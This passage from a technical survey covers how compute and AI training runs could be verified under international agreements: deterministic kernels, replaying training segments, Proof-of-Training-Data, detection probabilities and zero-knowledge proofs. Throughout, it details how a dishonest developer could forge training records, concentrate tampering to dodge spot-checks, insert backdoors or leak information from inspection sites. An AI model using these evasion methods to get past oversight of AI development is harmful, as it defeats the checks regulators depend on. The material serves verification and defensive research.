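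Tolerances are a bigger problem for training, because honest runs drift apart. The longer the stretch of training a verifier repeats, the wider the tolerance has to be, and the more sets of weights will pass. Srivastava and colleagues note that other researchers have forged evidence for earlier schemes that compared weights approximately. Badash and colleagues accept that differences between chips may be small in typical work, but point out that nobody has shown they stay small when an adversary chooses the numbers.

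### Exact results for inference

Inference is easier to make repeatable than training because it has no backward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes sending a model the same prompt 1,000 times and getting 80 different answers, mainly because the batch size changed. The company then wrote "batch-invariant" kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Cankaya estimates that these kernels reduce throughput by about 20 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on these kernels.

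The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further. Its technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels that it says give bit-for-bit reproducibility across training and inference. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a commentary on the design, the usual way of dividing a long text among parts of a chip changes the order of addition. To avoid this, DeepSeek wrote a pair of kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead, though all these results are its own account of its software. Its aims were easier debugging and consistent training, which suggests that a leading developer may want determinism for commercial reasons.

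Cankaya's approach leaves the prover's kernels alone and has the verifier reproduce their rounding. The prover has to record five things:

1. The model of chip.
2. The exact weights.
3. How it divided the work among chips.
4. The software versions, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each pass through the model.

The settings that affect the results stay mostly fixed while a model is in use, except for the batch size, which takes one extra number per pass to record. With this record, the verifier can repeat the work on the same type of chip. Ten repeated runs on each of seven NVIDIA products gave identical results. In wider tests, the only true nondeterminism came from atomic additions in certain kernels for models with weights compressed to integers.

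The verifier also doesn't need the prover's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates an NVIDIA chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, including the order of every sum and the chip's approximate exponentials and square roots. Cankaya tested it on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that alternates attention and feed-forward blocks. For a feed-forward block, the program matched every intermediate value on four types of chip (A100, L40, L40S and H100). For an attention block processing 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values. It also reproduced a full pass through the model on an A100. The main exception was an H100 processing only 100 tokens, where one operation used a proprietary kernel and about 38 percent of its values differed.

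Badash and colleagues achieved the same kind of match for matrix multiplication alone, with no errors in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. They think the method could be used to check training as well as inference, but left whole models and training across many chips to future work.

Cankaya's result also reveals a drawback of batch-invariant kernels. With ordinary kernels, rounding errors depend on the batch size, so they can expose a prover who lies about it. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence, so an agreement might require provers to use kernels whose rounding depends on the facts the verifier wants to check.

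### Exact results for training

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor with a different type of chip to be able to repeat a training run exactly. Their method works as follows:

1. The trainer calculates each layer's output with 64-bit numbers and rounds it to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between chips.
2. If a result lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit values, another chip might round it the other way, so the trainer records whether it rounded up or down.
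3. The auditor repeats the training and follows the record wherever its own chip would have rounded differently.

Rounding to whole numbers shows why the record is necessary. If the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. The auditor knows from the record to round down instead.

The method gave identical weights on all three types of chip when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. But the records were large, at about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2, or roughly 40 gigabytes for one pass through a dataset of only 1.1 million tokens. The auditor used almost none of this data, making only 20 to 25 corrections per step.

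A dishonest trainer could also choose which way to round. If the auditor copied n of these choices, the trainer could pick from 2^n slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let it plant a backdoor of its choice, because all of those models come from the agreed data and settings, but they want more research on the risk.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the method for assuming, without any guarantee, that differences between chips always stay within the extra digits. The method also needs higher precision than the finished model uses, whereas developers now commonly train with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time.

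The software library RepOps removes the need to record rounding decisions by fixing the order of addition. In a matrix multiplication, the chip can still work on different entries of the result at the same time, because the entries don't affect one another. Within each entry, it adds the products one by one from first to last. Any chip that follows the same arithmetic standard will then get the same answer. This is slower, because the chip cannot split up a long sum. The tested version supports only 32-bit numbers and a single chip. Its developers expect the same principle to work across many chips but left that to future work.

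Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report a much smaller slowdown from deterministic training. They used existing software with deterministic options for attention, matrix multiplication and communication. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s in one server. At 2,048 tokens per text, an average training step took 540.3 milliseconds with these options and 531.8 without them.

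| Method | Training task | Hardware | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | Three older NVIDIA types, separately | 20–40% |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | Llama, 1 billion parameters | One A100 | 67% |
| Fixed order | Llama, 1 billion parameters | One T4, a smaller chip | 374% |
| Fixed order | Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion parameters | One A100 | 126% |
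| Deterministic settings (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Llama, 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens per text | Eight H100s | 1.6% |
| Deterministic settings | Same model, 4,096 tokens | Eight H100s | 3.9% |
| Deterministic settings | Same model, 8,192 tokens | Eight H100s | 8.2% |

Recorded rounding and a fixed order of operations let different types of chip produce the same results. Deterministic settings make a run repeatable only on the same type of chip, so a verifier would need either that type or an exact imitation of its arithmetic.

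Most of the slowdown from deterministic settings comes from the backward pass through attention. Fast kernels for this step use atomic additions, while the deterministic versions make parallel threads wait for one another. This slows the step by 23 to 82 percent, and more for longer texts. Deterministic matrix multiplication added only about 0.8 percent to total training time, and deterministic communication added almost nothing.

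Cankaya did not test the backward pass, so the bit-exact results for inference may not carry over to training. The best sign that they might is the DeepSeek report, which Cankaya cites as evidence that frontier developers already prefer deterministic kernels for training. Liu and Sharma (2026) provide some direct evidence at a smaller scale in *Training Witnesses*. Their system replays randomly chosen training steps, and they tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs spread over several machines. It added at most 19 percent to the time of a 2-billion-parameter run, including the time spent recording evidence.

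### Repeatability across a whole cluster

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, determinism would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million on a training budget of $100 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, about 2,000 times as many as the researchers used in their test. Whether their percentages would hold at that scale depends partly on how developers divide the work.

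The test used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. Frontier developers usually combine this with tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within each layer among the chips in a server. The chips must then add up their partial results at every layer, an operation called all-reduce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that NVIDIA's fast all-reduce method stopped being deterministic above 128 megabytes. The two deterministic alternatives reduced bandwidth by 64 and 89 percent.

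They estimate that even the better alternative could make each step 6 to 10 percent longer. Elsewhere they expect the effect to be small because chips can calculate and communicate at the same time, citing a 100-megabyte all-reduce that takes about 0.6 milliseconds. However, that example is below the size at which the problem begins, and they had not yet tested the combination in a full run. They propose writing a custom kernel, which seems feasible because the number of chips and the message sizes stay fixed throughout training. All-reduces between servers were deterministic at every size they tried, but they used only two servers.

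The data pipeline also has to be repeatable. A verifier that restarts from a checkpoint has to resume at the same position in the same shuffled dataset. Even a fixed random seed may not be enough. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard random-number function gave varying results for long inputs, and had to write a replacement.

Reinforcement learning makes a training run harder to repeat exactly because the model generates its own training data. A change in batch size can alter one token of an answer, which alters the rest of the answer and then the weights. The prover would need to record the sampling seeds and either use batch-invariant kernels or record the batch sizes. The tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did not cover reinforcement learning.

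Software updates can break repeatability in the middle of a run. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. A developer could still update its software during a months-long run, but it would have to record when, and the verifier would have to keep the old versions. Replacing a broken chip should be less of a problem. A100s from two cloud companies gave identical results, as did H100s and H200s, though A100s and H100s differed from each other.

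Even deterministic software cannot prevent hardware faults. Chips sometimes flip a bit without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, a run of 10 million chip-hours would have 100 to 1,000 of them. If one of these faults affected a recorded result, an honest repeat would not match it. A prover could also try to pass off deliberate changes as faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem, and solving it would first require better data on how often current chips fail and in what patterns.

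## Checking a training transcript by re-running samples

Once a run is repeatable, a verifier can check it by re-running only a sample. The checkpoints divide the run into segments, each with a recorded start, data and end. The verifier can pick segments at random, re-run them and compare the results with the record. A few hundred checks will almost certainly expose a prover who falsified a large part of the transcript, but they will usually miss one who falsified a single segment out of thousands. Researchers have therefore added tests that cover every segment and take less compute than re-running it.

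### The procedure

1. Before the run, the prover commits to the training code, the random seed and the data in the order the model will see them.
2. During the run, the prover saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment and commits to it. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer's state, because nobody can resume the same training without it.
3. After the run, the verifier draws segments at random.
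4. For each drawn segment, the prover hands over the starting checkpoint, the data and the final checkpoint. The verifier checks that they match the commitments.
5. The verifier trains from the starting checkpoint on that data and compares its result with the prover's final checkpoint.

If training is exactly repeatable, the last step only has to compare two hashes. Otherwise the verifier measures how far apart the two results are. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, express the gap as a share of the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

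e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the set of weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the set the prover recorded at the end, and ŵ is the set the verifier gets by re-running the segment. The bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. The error is 0 if ŵ matches w′ exactly, and 1 if the prover skipped the training and recorded the same checkpoint twice. The verifier accepts any error below a tolerance, which has to allow for numerical differences between chips. *OVIG* (2026) notes that many such checks reduce a whole interval of training to one distance between endpoints, so quite different deviations can look the same.

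The verifier must keep its choice of segments secret until the prover has committed to all of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing fine-tuning services, shows that if the audit begins during training, the provider can observe when the auditor's protected hardware is busy and infer something about how it picks samples. Nguyen and colleagues found a related weakness in their own design. If the verifier announces a fixed number of draws one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, a prover who has seen the last draw can fabricate the rest of the run without risk of being caught. They suggest deciding whether to check each segment independently, with a fixed probability, so that the prover can't use past draws to predict later ones.

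The verifier also has to check that each segment starts from the weights with which the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends in the model the prover submitted. Otherwise a prover could record segments from one run and submit the model from another. These checks need only the hashes, so they take little enough compute that the verifier can run them on the whole transcript.

### From ownership disputes to treaties

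Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 as Proof-of-Learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, since the developer who trained it has intermediate checkpoints that a thief with only the final weights lacks. As Shavit describes the method, the verifier first checks that the initial weights look random. It then picks pairs of checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart, re-runs the training between them and accepts the record if each result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. Later researchers forged records that passed the check, using less computation than honest training would have.

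Verifying a treaty requires stronger protection against forged transcripts than proving ownership of a model does. Proof-of-Learning only has to make forgery take more computation than training, because a thief who must retrain the model has gained little by stealing it. A state hiding a forbidden run has already trained the model and knows the true transcript, and it might be willing to use the same amount of computation again to produce a false one.

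### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address this harder problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* with an approach called Proof-of-Training-Data. It has to deal with two kinds of lie. The prover might invent checkpoints that no training produced, which re-running can expose. The prover might also find a different, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final weights, and re-running would then confirm the lie because every segment would match.

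A forger could look for such a dataset in two known ways. It could choose "random" initial weights that already lie close to the target, or it could craft training examples that push the weights toward the target. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud block both by making the random seed depend on the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator then turns the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the data.

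Changing a single comma in the dataset now gives different initial weights and a completely different order of training examples. To craft an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the forger would have to know what the weights will be when the model reaches that example. But the weights depend on the order, which depends on the finished dataset, including the crafted example. The argument that nobody can get around this circular dependence is informal. It fails for very simple models, which reach the same final weights from any starting point, and the researchers left exactly which neural networks are safe to future work.

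The scheme also requires the whole dataset to exist before training starts, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. If the data arrives in large batches, the prover can compute a new seed for each batch. That would not help when the data depends on the latest weights. This is a serious gap because developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning.

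### Using what a model has just memorized

The second part of Proof-of-Training-Data detects invented checkpoints without any re-running. It relies on temporary overfitting: for a while after a language model has trained on a text, it predicts that text better than similar texts it has never seen. If the loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, the verifier can define the memorization of a text d by a checkpoint W as:

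M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on d)

The held-out texts are the last items in the shuffled data, and the prover leaves them out of training. The prover cannot choose convenient ones because the seed determines which texts come last.

On average, memorization of a segment's data peaks at the checkpoint right after the segment and then slowly fades. The verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint has memorized its own declared data better than data from the rest of the run. Suppose the verifier samples 100 texts from a segment and measures how much the model's memorization of each one rose during that segment. If the prover lied about the order, about 50 of the texts should show a rise above the median for the whole dataset. If 65 do, the probability of that happening by chance is about 0.2 percent, which is strong evidence that the declared order is right.

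A similar comparison puts an upper bound on how much data the prover could have skipped. The verifier sets a threshold that 10 percent of held-out texts fall below. Texts the model trained on should rarely fall below it, but about 10 percent of skipped texts will, because they behave like held-out ones. If the prover skipped half of a segment, at least 5 percent of the segment's declared texts will fall below the threshold. Conversely, if only 1 percent fall below it, the prover skipped at most about a tenth of the declared texts.

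Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested these ideas mainly on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had released the exact order of the training data. The memorization effect was clearer in the larger models. It seemed to weaken near the end of training, when developers usually make the updates smaller.

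The researchers then simulated four kinds of forgery:

- **Gluing.** The transcript switched from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint, as if to hide what the second run had trained on before that point. The weights jumped abruptly at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the data from before it.
- **Interpolation.** After the fifth checkpoint, the forger filled the gap to a final model with weighted averages of the two. This avoided a sudden jump and could even be tuned to give a smooth loss curve. The memorization test still exposed the averages, using 1 percent of the data, because no training had produced them.
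- **Skipping data.** The prover left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared data. Across 20 random seeds, again with 1 percent of the data, the test consistently told these segments from honest ones.
- **Adding data.** The prover secretly added 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent of computer code, to one of the 18 segments. The memorization test found nothing, because a verifier cannot test for texts it does not know about. But the weights moved unusually far during the altered segment, and re-running it confirmed that the record was false.

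In the full protocol, the verifier applies the low-compute tests to every segment, then re-runs any segments that look suspicious, along with some random ones. The random ones matter because a prover who added data to every segment would leave no single segment that stood out. The low-compute tests calculate the loss four times for each sampled text, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the text. With a 1 percent sample, the tests use 4 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent of the original training compute. Re-running segments takes additional compute.

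The protocol misses modest amounts of data added to a few segments, so it cannot yet detect most copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers). It also misses direct changes to the weights that are small enough to pass as noise. A prover might shrink a suspicious jump by secretly lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, or by skipping some declared data to make room for undeclared data. Nobody had tested whether such combinations would damage the model.

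Liu and Sharma cite the poor detection of added data as a reason for building their system differently. It fingerprints the weights at every training step by projecting them onto fixed random directions and hashing the result. The fingerprint at the end of each step must match the one at the start of the next, so the trainer can't insert an undeclared update between them. They prove that a change which leaves the fingerprint intact must alter many weights at once, which makes random replays more likely to expose it. However, the fast version depends on scrambled software running on the trainer's own machine, and assumes that the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, one of the system's intended uses, but it is much less so when the trainer is a state with an intelligence service.

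### Judging whether a run looks genuine

Nguyen and colleagues start from a different problem. Two honest runs of the same procedure with different random seeds give different weights, so a scientist who retrains a colleague's model cannot tell from the weights alone whether the colleague was honest. SciCheck instead asks whether a run looks like something the declared procedure would have produced. It combines this judgment with re-execution:

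1. The scientist posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, the architecture, the settings and the training procedure.
2. The verifier trains its own reference model from the blueprint and records 15 or 16 statistics at each step, such as the size of the update and the change in loss.
3. The scientist trains the real model, reports the same statistics and commits to checkpoints along the way.
4. A program that learned from the reference run judges whether the scientist's statistics look normal.
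5. The verifier re-runs ten random segments of 50 steps each.

The team tested SciCheck on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one, an autoencoder, learned to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 runs, of which 405 were honest. In the dishonest runs, the scientist reversed the direction of some updates, corrupted some of the data, or stopped early and made up the rest of the record.

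| Run | Physics classifier | Cat and dog classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, but rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Reversed updates, accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrupted data, accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% fabricated, accepted | 37.8% | 46.7% | 31.1% |
| 30% fabricated, accepted | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 50% fabricated, accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Re-execution alone was as accurate as the full system for two of the networks and slightly more accurate for the third. The statistics could expose strong tampering with the updates. If a cheat flips the signs of a random share s of the entries in an update, the average entry is multiplied by 1 − 2s, and one of the statistics is multiplied by the square of that. The judge always caught flips of 30 percent of the entries, which cut the statistic to 16 percent of its honest value, but usually missed flips of 10 percent, which left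 it at 64 percent.

None of the statistical detectors the team tried could reliably tell fabricated runs from honest ones. The forger copied the statistics from its last genuine epoch and added a little noise. The detectors ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A prover can report any statistics, so their resemblance to those of an honest run is weak evidence unless the verifier can tie them to the actual computation.

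The reference run also makes the check slow. A complete check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, although re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. For a frontier model, a verifier would want to keep the spot-check and drop the reference run. The experiments are weak evidence of how the check would perform against a skilled forger, since the forger they used just recorded the same checkpoint repeatedly for the steps it had skipped. Still, one fabricated run passed even though the verifier had sampled a partly fabricated segment. The forger had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, below that network's tolerance of 0.65.

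### How many segments to check

Most of the misses in the table follow from simple probability. Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them. A single random draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f. The prover escapes only if all k draws do, which has probability (1 − f)^k. The verifier therefore catches at least one false segment with probability:

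P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the run is fabricated and the verifier draws ten samples, the prover escapes detection with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Nguyen and colleagues found in experiments that 31 to 49 percent of such runs passed the spot-check. They calculate that the verifier would need 29 samples to bring the chance of escape below 5 percent.

If 100 of 10,000 segments are false, f is 0.01, and the probability that 300 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only one is false, the same 300 checks have about a 3 percent chance of finding it.

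| Segments checked | 100 of 10,000 false | 10 of 10,000 false | 1 of 10,000 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The formula assumes that the draws are independent. A verifier that never draws the same segment twice does slightly better, finding a single false segment 30 percent of the time with 3,000 checks. The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which requires a tight enough tolerance.

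The formula does not include the total number of segments. Cankaya points out that the work needed to rule out a given share of false records does not grow with the amount of computing the verifier monitors. Using smaller segments therefore reduces the computing needed for checks. Checking 300 segments repeats 3 percent of the training if it is divided into 10,000 equal segments, but only 0.03 percent if it is divided into a million. The checks are just as likely in either case to catch a prover who falsified 1 percent of the segments.

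Finer segments need more checkpoints, however, and Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes. At one terabyte each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 10 petabytes and a million would fill an exabyte. If training is exactly repeatable, the prover could commit to the hash of every intermediate state, store only a few of the states and regenerate the others when the verifier asks for them.

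*Trusting What You Cannot See* concludes that an attacker (here, the prover) facing random checks does best to concentrate its tampering in as few blocks as possible. In the gluing forgery, for example, only the segment that joins the two runs is false, yet the second run could have trained on any amount of undeclared data before that point. Random re-running would probably miss the join, but a check on the size of every weight change would flag it because the weights jump there. A small backdoor causes no such jump, so neither method is likely to find it.

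### Why an uncertain check can still deter

A 3 percent chance of detection may be enough if the punishment is severe. Cankaya bases this argument on Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Most cryptography tries to make cheating impossible, even for an attacker who does not care about being noticed. Aumann and Lindell studied the covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to remain undetected. On Cankaya's reading, the verifier deters such an opponent when:

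(probability of detection) × (cost of being caught) > (expected gain)

To deter cheating, the loss from being caught needs to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95 percent, but more than 33 times as large if the chance is 3 percent. A prover who falsifies one segment in each of 23 separate runs, with a 3 percent chance of detection each time, has about an even chance of being caught at least once. The prover also can't be sure which tests it will face. Shavit suggests that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

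The argument depends on the prover expecting a real penalty. A state that believed a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage might not care what happened after the model was discovered, and one that planned to leave the agreement anyway would have little to lose. Other governments might also hesitate to punish a powerful country. Random checks work best against violations that take a long time to benefit the violator, because the verifier then has time to find them and respond.

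The accusation must also be believable. The threat of punishment won't deter cheating if the prover can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which errors are normal, and agreeing in advance on an investigation that attributes each failure to error or malice.

Finally, a state can build a copy of the verification system, test attacks on it in private, and use only those that worked reliably. The true probability of detection could therefore be lower than the formula's estimate, although the state would still have to defeat every layer of the real system at once, including any test it did not know about.

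### Where to re-run the segments

Re-running a segment requires the full weights, data and code, which the prover will not hand to a rival. Shavit proposes re-running segments on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The cluster would check the prover's files against the hashes and report only whether each segment passed. Scher and Thiergart think that partial re-running at such a site could verify practically every property of a training run. Harack and colleagues include a similar data center in a scheme they believe could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

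In the MIRI system, each side relies on its own chips, so the two sides don't need chips that they both trust. At least three small clusters, with hardware and software from different suppliers, would sit inside the prover's data center. The prover would trust one, the verifier another, and a third party a third. Each cluster would receive the same inputs and do the same work, and nothing would leave the site unless their outputs matched.

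Modern AI chips are so complicated that even a single country may struggle to secure one. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into a simple computer that its owner can trust and a fast AI chip that nobody has to trust. The simple computer sends the starting checkpoint and the data to the AI chip but withholds the result that the prover claimed. It then compares the chip's output with the claimed result itself. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match because it does not have the claimed result.

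The prover's main worry is what the site might reveal. Several routes out remain even when no cable carries the files themselves:

- The verifier's equipment could hide information in the timing or the brightness of its signals, so the prover would re-send each message through a device like the one that evens out the timing of the taps' hashes.
- The verifier's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer. The resulting disagreement would block the report, and the blocked report would itself send one bit to the verifier. Both sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.
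- Radio signals, sound and the power supply could all carry information out of the room. How to power the site safely is still an open question.

The evaluation site can tolerate much less leakage than the rest of the data center. Elsewhere, the verifier can tolerate a slow leak because a prover would have to move a great deal of data to smuggle out a model. At the evaluation site, the verifier's own programmable machines handle the prover's secrets, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. However, the site might occupy only three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data center. One shared site would be easier to guard than a site in every data center, but the files would have to leave their data centers to reach it.

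One precedent from nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system that analyzes radiation readings from a warhead on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives inspectors only a yes or no. Re-running AI training takes far more computing power. Suppose each cluster at the site had 100 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Re-running one ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's training would take about 20 minutes, and 300 such segments would take about four days. For a training run a thousand times larger, 300 segments, each still one ten-thousandth of the run, would take about 11 years.

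A verifier of the largest runs would therefore need much shorter segments or a much larger site. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggest that the verifier could instead ask the prover to re-run a chosen segment on the prover's own cluster and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then test those smaller segments in the same way, and repeat the process until the segments were small enough for it to handle. Cryptographic proofs might eventually make the site unnecessary, but for now they are far slower than ordinary re-running.

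### What a valid transcript leaves open

A transcript that passes every check is good evidence that the declared code and data produced a particular set of weights, but not that the data was harmless. If the prover planted a backdoor through a few altered texts in an approved dataset, re-running the segment would reproduce the backdoor, and the weights would match perfectly. The verifier knows which data to examine, but no team of inspectors can read trillions of tokens. Cankaya suggests that language models could do some of the reading inside the evaluation site, though the prover might hide instructions to those models in the data.

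The transcript also does not show how much computing went into producing the training data. A developer could train a powerful model at a secret site, have it write millions of worked solutions, and declare them as ordinary training text. The declared run would be small and genuine, but much of the new model's ability would come from a run the verifier never saw.

The starting weights raise a similar problem. Shavit describes a prover that reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended, so that each stays under the limit. The verifier could prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights generated by a public formula and a short seed. But fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the verifier would also need a valid transcript for that model and for any earlier model it was based on.

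Training can also continue after the transcript ends, so the verifier has to compare the hash of the final checkpoint with that of the deployed model, and repeat the comparison whenever the developer updates the model. A developer could also provide flawless transcripts for every model it admits to training while it trains another on the rest of its chips.

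## Proving training without revealing the model or data

Re-running segments at a shared site puts the prover's weights and data on machines that partly belong to a rival. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The prover would do the work on its own computers and send the verifier a short file, which the verifier could check on its own machine. The verifier would never handle the weights or the data, and neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The obstacle is that proving a training step currently takes thousands of times as long as performing it.

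### How a short proof can cover a long computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. For a single training step, the prover would claim that it knows weights and data that match two commitments, and that one step of the agreed procedure on that data turns those weights into new ones that match a third.

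The proof can be much shorter than the computation because a random test can expose an error anywhere in a large calculation. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover says that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Instead of multiplying the matrices, the verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 10), and compares two results:

- A × (B × r) = A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)
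- C × r = (239, 543)

If the prover had changed the 22 in C to 23, the second result would begin with 249. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this test (Freivalds' algorithm) needs about 8 × 10^8 multiplications, compared with 4.4 × 10^12 for multiplying the matrices.

In this simple form, the verifier has to see the matrices. Most proof systems for large language models use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which treats the entries of a matrix as values of a polynomial. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and sumcheck can check a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a million terms take about 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial. At the end, the verifier needs the value of each matrix's polynomial at only one random point, and the prover can use a special kind of commitment to prove that value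 without revealing the matrix. A false claim passes only if two different polynomials happen to agree at the random points, which is extremely unlikely with around 2^256 points to choose from.

### Proving one training step

Researchers have gone furthest with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. The developer freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to some of them the product of two thin matrices, which are all that training changes. A matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million weights, but two thin matrices of width 8 have only 80,000 between them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, describe a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves a LoRA step from start to finish:

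1. **Commitments.** The prover commits to the frozen weights, the thin matrices, the training data and the intermediate values that the step produces. The commitment to the frozen weights can serve for every step.
2. **Forward pass.** Sumcheck proves the matrix multiplications. Other operations, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums and products, so the two sides agree on a table of valid inputs and outputs. The prover then shows that every pair it used appears in the table.
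3. **Backward pass.** The calculation of how each weight should change also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and sumcheck works for these too. Further tables cover the slopes of the non-linear functions.
4. **Update.** The prover shows that the new weights follow from the old weights, the calculated changes and the declared learning rate.

The intermediate values are far larger than the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The computation fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover processes the layers one at a time.

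Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the proofs form a chain. The verifier could check thousands of proofs individually, or the prover can combine them. To do this, the prover runs the verifier's checking program on two proofs and produces a third proof showing that both passed. Repeating this leaves a single proof for the whole run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

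Folding saves time for the verifier but not for the prover, which still has to prove every step. At the 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step that Akgül and colleagues report, 10,000 steps would take two to four days to prove. Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for these figures, so they are hard to compare with those of other systems.

### Why most proofs describe a rounded copy

Sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, so it uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, where nothing is rounded and the order of a sum doesn't matter. GPUs use floating-point numbers, which are rounded as they are added, so the order can change the result. Even Freivalds' algorithm can reject a correctly computed result, because A × (B × r) and C × r are rounded at different points and may not match exactly.

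Most systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers. They multiply every value by the same scale and round the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, for example, the weight 0.12345 becomes 123. The proof then covers a calculation with these whole numbers, which differs slightly from the one the GPU performed.

Proving a fixed-point copy of the computation may be acceptable for inference, where the outputs are usually close to the original's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it unacceptable for verifying training, because the aim is to show that the chips carried out particular operations. A fixed-point copy of a long training run would probably also end with different weights from the real run.

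The developer could instead do the real training in arithmetic that suits the proof. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. Xia and colleagues regard it as an open question whether training in such number formats preserves accuracy.

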